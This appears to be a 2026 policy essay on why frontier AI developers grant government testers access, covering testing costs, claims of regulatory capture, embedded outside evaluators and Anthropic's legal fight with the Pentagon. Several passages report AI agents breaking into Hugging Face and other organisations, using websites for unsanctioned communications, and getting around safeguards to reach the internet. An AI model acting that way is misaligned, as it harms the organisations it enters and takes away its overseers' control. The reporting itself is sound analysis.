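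The prospect of Congress overriding state laws gives an individual company only a weak reason to grant access, because every developer would benefit, including those that had refused to take part. Federal testing also would not replace what the three state laws require, because they deal mainly with disclosure, incident reports and audits. At most, a record of successful tests could help the industry persuade Congress that a federal system works.

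### What access costs a developer

The work takes up the time of skilled staff. OpenAI's engineers met UK AISI about once a week and built special versions of their systems for it to attack. Anthropic kept in daily contact with government testers during critical phases. If ten engineers who each cost $1 million a year spent three months on it, their time would cost $2.5 million. Even several times that hypothetical amount would be a minor expense for a company that earns billions.

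Delaying a release can cost far more, but a test doesn't always cause a delay. The private testers received access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, and the public release followed 36 days later, on July 9. A 30-day government test that started on the same day as the private tests would have finished before the release and added no delay. A test that had to wait for a nearly finished model, reportedly the preferred timing under the August framework, could have added up to 30 days and been much more expensive than the tests of 2025.

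Developers sometimes impose similar delays on themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. A month of government testing may be tolerable to a company that would have waited anyway. However, a company that has agreed to wait for officials cannot end the delay whenever it is satisfied, as OpenAI could.

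Sharing a model also risks a leak. OpenAI says nearly 200 early-access partners used GPT-5.5 before its release, so a few government testers would have added little to the number of people who could talk about it. But government testers may receive much more dangerous material than partners do. OpenAI gave UK AISI model versions with some protections removed, along with internal policy guidance, and Anthropic supplied completely unprotected models and details of how its safeguards worked. If stolen, this material would help an attacker plan an attack.

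Testing can also lead to accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Some cyber tests use models with lowered safeguards, so an accident can do more damage than one involving the commercial product. The developer may be blamed even if someone else ran the test.

The burden on companies has stayed small partly because the testing has been limited. A developer gives up little by agreeing to a test if it can still decide when to launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public although UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks, and UK AISI could not verify the final fix for the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its best-known findings came from attacking the system after release, too late to delay the launch. Only some of CAISI's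 40 or more evaluations involved unreleased models.

A restriction on the launch itself is much harder to explain as a bargain. *GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a rollout over several weeks in which only recipients approved by the White House had access at first. Testing the model did not require making other customers wait, so the value of the test alone cannot explain why OpenAI agreed, though it may have had other reasons.

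### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the companies' real benefit is protection from competition. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them, and that established firms particularly value rules that keep newcomers out.

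In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his fear of increasingly powerful AI. The following month Yann LeCun, then a senior scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not a neutral observer, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing such models.

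Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the first charge in a public statement that month. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense for the company. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that this law would crush small start-ups, but not to the suspicion that Anthropic benefits when the public fears AI. A company known for caution can use that reputation to win customers whatever the law says. Sacks was also complaining about state laws, not federal testing, which the administration he served had chosen to continue.

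### Which companies the rules favour

A review can favour large companies if it costs every company about the same amount. A $10 million review would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $100 million. The smaller company would also have fewer engineers to spare and might not know which officials to contact in Washington.

The American rules currently avoid most of this problem because the August framework mainly burdens the leading developers. A start-up without a covered model bears none of that burden, and the exemption for open-weight models is the opposite of what LeCun feared. A smaller company could still be at a disadvantage later if it built a closed model capable enough to be covered and had to go through the process for the first time.

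Other parts of the system favour incumbents more clearly. The companies that helped with the framework already have working relationships with the people who apply it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without such criteria, neither a new developer nor a potential customer can predict who will get early access.

There is some evidence that OpenAI wanted a federal system, but much less that its aim was to exclude rivals. Lehane said the company was taking part in discussions that helped shape the framework, and he wanted CAISI strengthened. OpenAI has also described working with Congress on mandatory safety requirements, which would bind its competitors too. Lehane recounted a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an American-led forum that would make the technology available to nations and companies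 that took part and followed its rules. Such a forum could become hard for outsiders to join. But the reasons Lehane gave were national security and consistent testing, and he objected to state rules partly because of the burden on start-ups.

Anthropic's conduct also only partly fits the charge. It said it would share its approach to nuclear safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, so that any developer could adopt something similar, which would lower rivals' costs. In June 2026 the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market, which a captured regulator would be very unlikely to do. Anthropic may have sought influence and failed to get it, but the 2026 access rules do not look like something it designed for its own benefit.

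### What the view predicts

If companies cooperate because it pays, they should readily accept tests that cost little and produce useful findings, but resist requests to postpone or limit a launch, because either can cost more in a day than an entire test. They should also ask for better testing, as OpenAI has done by urging policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that gave CAISI access only out of fear would have little reason to want it stronger, unless it preferred CAISI to a more intrusive agency such as the NSA.

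If companies cooperate because testing benefits them, a tester's competence should matter more to them than its power. Anthropic's list of outside evaluators includes CAISI, UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and cannot punish anyone. If CAISI lost its best staff and stopped finding flaws, developers should lose interest in working with it. Under the dependence view, they would continue for as long as they feared the government behind it.

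Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request to keep new models from UK AISI, even though UK AISI had repeatedly found flaws that developers wanted to fix. This does not fit this view well, because a company interested only in the quality of the testing would have refused. Anthropic probably valued the White House's goodwill more than another round of findings, and a company that gives up useful testing for goodwill may be doing so because it depends on the government.

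## The view that companies comply because they share the aim

The decision rule assumed that a company cares only about money. People who think their models could do great harm would also consider the harm a test might prevent. They might agree to a test even if it earned them nothing and nobody would punish them for refusing. On this view, officials mostly ask for things the companies already want to do.

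The best evidence for this view is that the leading developers sought outside oversight years before the disputes of 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. The same year, Anthropic publicly asked for $15 million in extra funding for NIST, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic also let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. NIST announced its own agreement with the company two months later.

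### What the companies asked for

Anthropic made a detailed proposal on June 10, 2026, eight days after the executive order. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. He wanted qualified third parties to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

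The rules would apply to Anthropic itself. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that they would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

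Two days after the essay, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models. The company obeyed but objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had taken this position before the order, so the company did not invent it to defend itself.

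OpenAI took a similar position later, in worse circumstances. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" on September 9. The company wanted Congress to require common testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that it asked for evaluation gates before deployment, which would go well beyond the voluntary American system. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, in July, and Reuters had just reported that they had used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned communications. OpenAI could therefore expect new rules and had good reason to want a say in them.

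Both companies renewed their calls on November 30. Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and company president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold.

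### Why a call for regulation proves little

A company that asks for a law gives up little until Congress passes one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first called for slower development in September.

Companies with different motives could make the same request. A company might fear the government and prefer a statute with clear limits to improvised orders. Another might want an advantage and welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. David Sacks again explained Amodei's proposals this way in November. Amodei's September plan included an antitrust waiver that would let developers agree on limits to the rate of progress, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Such an agreement could make AI safer, but it would also spare the developers some of the expense of racing each other.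 Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) pointed to two more possible motives, the companies' planned stock market listings and the approaching midterm elections.

Some of what the companies said is harder to explain by self-interest. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei arguing that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying a federal AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. The companies' calls for regulation also went against the president, who had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", so fear of the White House would have been a reason to keep quiet.

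Many employees seem to share the concern. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people at frontier AI companies who had signed a public statement of that name by late July. 267 of them signed anonymously and so gained no publicity from it. Employees' views could influence a company even if its executives did not share them, because developers compete for staff. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He wrote that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company might therefore give testers access because its engineers share the concern and it wants to keep them.

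Better evidence would be a company accepting a large loss when it faced no threat of sanction. Even a sincere company may do this less often than its statements suggest, because competitors can get ahead if it stops alone. OpenAI gave this reason for wanting shared standards. A company that asks for a law while continuing to compete may therefore be sincere, but its statements alone can't show whether it is.

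### Letting evaluators inside

On September 12 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, including during training, and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such access can reveal much more than a test of a finished model.

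The companies became more guarded when they negotiated the terms. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes how Anthropic later conceded much of this control in its agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but not access to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question the redactions.

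Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval before it publishes. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. That partnership gives Accenture a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed them because nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot remove a finding from their reports merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to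 employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the September accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

These arrangements are stronger evidence of a shared aim than the essays, because an evaluator who can publish without permission may damage the company's reputation. METR's terms are the most persuasive because Anthropic gave up its veto. The disputes over secrecy do not prove that the companies were insincere, because a developer that fears its own model still has reason to keep competitors from copying it.

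### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies also slowed their own work, and on November 30 the leaders of both cited this in support of stricter rules, as Grande (2026) reported. Most of these decisions followed an accident:

| Decision in 2026 | What preceded it |
|---|---|
| August: OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
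| August: Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests and riskier training for several weeks | Its models' break-ins at three organisations during tests |
| September: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised access to the internet |
| September: OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests, reported days after that incident |
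| November: Anthropic disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

The August entries come from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. A pause after an accident is consistent with real concern, but a company that cared only about money might also stop, to avoid lawsuits, lost customers or an investigation.

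GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case, because OpenAI's own tests gave it a reason not to sell a product. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on September 28. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny. Its agents had probed government websites, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the industry. Releasing a model known to exceed its limits would have been commercially and politically risky even for a company that did not share the government's aim. The White House, however, was not publicly pressing developers to slow down.

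The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November is the clearest case of a company slowing down without an accident or a known threat prompting it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead. But *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

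Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* was sceptical about the delay, because outsiders had never seen the original schedule and Anthropic had kept releasing products. Anthropic's shares also rose on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day. The blog still accepted that Anthropic had probably moved the date, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could bring legal liability. One purpose of the delay was to protect the model from theft, which a company that did not share the aim would also want to do.

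The same blog reports a larger claim by Amodei, that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be a considerable sacrifice, but the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own.

### The record against the view

OpenAI often resisted the kind of rules it now wants. Its *AI progress and recommendations* had argued that most uses of AI at the level of capability it had then should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described OpenAI's September call for regulation as a reversal and reported that the company had lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorsed. CNA's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a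 nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, as saying in December 2025 that American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards".

OpenAI said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities. This is plausible because its 2023 proposal had also exempted less powerful models from licences and audits. But OpenAI decided for itself when models had become dangerous enough to regulate, and it did so after its own accidents had made regulation more likely.

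Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently, but it weakened an important promise. Its safety policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But it means competition can override Anthropic's concern about danger. The later six-week delay arguably went further than the revised policy required, given how small Amodei said the gaps between companies were.

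The most systematic evidence concerns eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards, with no penalties for breaking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

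The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. Companies scored highest, at 92%, on helping people identify AI-generated images and audio, but many got credit only because they did not make such models. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The study gives the average for this as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible, since eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.

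The commitments also included sharing information with governments, and the study gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for this, because of their 2024 testing agreements. Google and Microsoft had made the same promise in July 2023 but did not sign testing agreements with CAISI until May 2026. The study measured what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published, especially on security. Even so, it suggests that signing a statement of shared aims is weak evidence that a company will open its models to officials.

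The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, conviction may explain the behaviour of a few developers much better than that of the whole industry.

### How a convinced company would behave

A company that shares the government's aim should give any competent tester access to its models before release, whether the tester is private, American or foreign, and even if the tester has no power over it. It should keep giving access if officials lose interest, and it should delay a launch when a test reveals a serious danger, even if the delay costs more than the company expects to gain.

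A company that shares the government's aim should also object to how officials exercise oversight, for instance through secret criteria or orders without evidence, but not to oversight itself. Anthropic's response in June fits this prediction well, but its apparent agreement to keep later models from UK AISI does not, because the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards only months earlier. A company that shares the aim would judge each request by whether it made the model safer, and would contest any that did not, even from a government that could hurt the company.

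## How much government contracts matter: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Although the demand concerned how the military could use a model, not whether officials could test one before release, the dispute is the best evidence of what a developer risks by refusing the American government. The sums involved also show whether the contracts themselves are large enough to make a company comply.

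### What the contracts are worth

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That same year, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced deals that gave agencies the companies' models for a dollar or less. In 2026 the Pentagon made further agreements to run models on its classified networks.

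| Developer | Ceiling of the 2025 Pentagon award | Price per agency in the 2025 civilian deal | New classified-network agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200m | $1 | No (Claude was already in use there) |
| OpenAI | $200m | $1 | Yes |
| Google | $200m | 47 cents | Yes |
| xAI | $200m | 42 cents | Yes |

The civilian deals bring in almost no money and make sense mainly as a way to win later sales. The Pentagon awards are small too. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million its ceiling allows, that would be only about 1.4% of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate in February 2026, as reported in Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Anthropic told investors in October that government agencies provided less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect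 business*.

The share has probably shrunk since the dispute began, because Anthropic's other sales grew quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $184 million a day, so the Pentagon contract's maximum value was little more than one day's sales.

The contract had some value beyond the money. Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael said that the department had relied on a single AI vendor, Anthropic, and Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes him as promising that this would never happen again. He also said that installing a model on classified systems took much more than putting software on a public cloud. Competitors therefore could not quickly copy Anthropic's position, which it stood to lose along with the revenue.

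xAI depends on the government much more than these figures suggest, because it belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Mint notes that SpaceX told its own investors that strong relationships with government agencies were critical to its business. A quarrel over an AI contract could sour those relationships and endanger far more than $200 million. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to protect.

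### The demand and the refusal

The American military was already using Claude when the dispute began. Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* reports that Anthropic says it had supported government work on classified networks since June 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal AI platform, but objected to limits in Anthropic's terms of use. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the terms to permit "all lawful uses".

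Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the court petition that gives this account. The Pentagon repeated its demand in January 2026. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

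If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who would decide doubtful cases, and very little about what the military would do with Claude. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could object that a programme amounted to mass surveillance even if government lawyers had approved it. The Pentagon wanted terms under which the lawyers' view would be final, and the military's freedom would grow whenever Congress loosened the law or officials reinterpreted it.

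The talks failed, and on February 27 President Trump wrote on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he also announced a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and did so on March 3 under two laws. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military".

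The contractor ban was the most far-reaching of these measures. Many large companies sell something to the Pentagon, and the ban, read literally, would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude even for payroll. Amodei replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Microsoft took a similar view and kept working with Anthropic outside defence.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy to define those limits, and on technical controls such as running the models only in the cloud. The Pentagon thus accepted terms on the same two issues it had disputed with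 Anthropic, but these terms left more of the decision to the government. xAI and Google also accepted lawful use as the general standard for classified work.

The other developers may have accepted for reasons other than fear. OpenAI gained a contract and a chance to replace its main competitor on classified networks, so it had a commercial reason to sign even if refusing would have carried no penalty. It may also have believed, as it said, that its terms protected the same principles.

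### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. An official quoted by Thubron said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical tool. Voters can remove a president who misuses military power, and Congress can forbid particular uses, but neither has much control over a company's terms of service. The objection would be just as strong if a company with very different politics wanted to restrict lawful uses of its software.

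The second argument was that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will not refuse a task halfway through. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought the California court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

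Models are also hard to inspect. Government lawyers said in July that the models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks and could change its behaviour in a later version. The Pentagon therefore had to trust Anthropic, and the failed negotiations had damaged that trust.

*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Michael made a broader version of the argument on CNBC on November 20. He said Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Because the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, he argued, a tool they could not use for their main work was a supply chain risk. The restrictions he described are much wider than the two in Anthropic's petition. He may have been referring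 to the company's ordinary terms, or describing the dispute loosely. But if he was right about the terms suppliers would have faced, Anthropic's limits were a bigger practical problem than the company suggested.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic said its two exceptions were narrow and had not affected any government mission. It did not claim a right to the contract, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. The company objected to the additional penalties, especially a label that the government had never before publicly applied to an American company.

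The Pentagon's own conduct made the security argument less convincing. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, and it kept pursuing work with the company after the designation. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco found this inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The Pentagon might have kept using Claude despite distrusting it because a military at war cannot replace a tool immediately, but that does not explain why it sought more business with Anthropic.

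The Pentagon had good reasons to look for another supplier, but those reasons are a much weaker justification for the contractor ban, because an aircraft manufacturer's use of Claude for payroll does not affect whether a weapon works.

### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. It sued in federal court in San Francisco on March 9, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*. That case covered the president's directive, the contractor ban and the designation under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

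| Measure | Whom it affected | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive, February 27 | All federal agencies | San Francisco court blocked it in March and found it unlawful in August |
| Ban on dealings with Anthropic | All defence contractors, including their non-military business | San Francisco court blocked it in March and found it unlawful in August |
| Designation under § 3252 | Pentagon suppliers | San Francisco court blocked it in March and set it aside in August |
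| Designation under FASCSA | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | D.C. Circuit left it in force in April and upheld it in September |

Anthropic won quickly in San Francisco, where Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, which suspends a measure while a case continues. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. Her order (Lin, 2026) restored the situation as of February 27 but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. She delayed its effect for seven days to give the government time to appeal, so the broad measures remained in force for at least 34 days.

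The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained vital technology during a war. They agreed that the case needed to be decided quickly.

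On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial on four of its five claims in the San Francisco case, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects. In an internal memorandum, the Pentagon had given the company's contact with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it, and that officials had misunderstood the technology in a way the company could easily have corrected.

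Anthropic lost its claim that the government had violated the separation of powers, along with its claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps, according to Law & Crime. The ruling did cover the final decisions of eight other agencies, including the Treasury, to stop using Anthropic's products. It protected Anthropic from punishment but left the Pentagon free to end the relationship by lawful means, as MeriTalk noted.

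In early September the Pentagon said the designation still stood. That was true of the FASCSA designation, which Lin's ruling did not cover, and on September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing tasks the department considered authorised. The judges in the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but ruled that the law depended on Anthropic's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

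The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticised this reasoning in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm pointed out that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

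The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the two and attributed the government's action to the failed contract talks. If Lin is right, a company might escape punishment by refusing quietly, but if the D.C. Circuit is right, staying quiet would not have helped because the government was responding to the refusal itself.

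On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

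If the September ruling survives, it will strengthen the government against other developers too. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and can release updates. On the majority's reasoning, a defence secretary could probably find grounds to designate any of them. A developer's safety from designation would depend less on the law than on its relations with the secretary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wondered whether the same logic would cover a logistics company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. The technology trade association CCIA criticised the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

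### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its military contracts and its place as the Pentagon's preferred AI supplier, but Claude did not disappear from the department entirely. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out war, supply-chain activities and the uses Anthropic had refused, but he did not rule out other uses.

The company claimed much larger losses elsewhere. It told the court in March that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Its executives said in sworn statements that one partner had switched to a competitor's model, ending expected business worth more than $100 million, and that the dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million. Together these amounts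 exceed the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. No court has calculated Anthropic's losses, and the company had an incentive to emphasise them because a company seeking an injunction has to show that it is suffering serious harm.

Other companies gave independent evidence that the label worried customers. The design software company Figma used Claude for AI features in products it sold to federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma warned investors in May that the dispute might hurt those sales. Anyone building a product for the government now had a reason to choose another model, or at least to have one as a backup.

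Anthropic described a similar danger in its share prospectus in October, warning that customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, whatever the outcome in court (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over those they leave out, so the warning does not show whether customers have done any of this.

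The revenue figures show no sign of a collapse:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73bn | 132% |
| April to June | $11.56bn | 144% |
| July to September | $16.96bn | 47% |

The first figure is the first-half revenue of $16.29 billion given in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), minus second-quarter revenue. The growth rates come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Growth sped up in the first full quarter after the designation. It slowed in the third quarter, but by then the company was much larger and June's export controls had interrupted sales of two models. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September.

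Anthropic's rapid growth could hide a large loss from the dispute. A hypothetical loss of $2 billion in the first nine months of the year would have reduced revenue by less than 6%, which nobody could detect in sales that more than doubled in each of the first two quarters. Anthropic was also short of computing power, according to Particle News. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants its product can replace a customer who leaves, with little effect on total revenue. The same loss would hurt more once supply caught up with demand.

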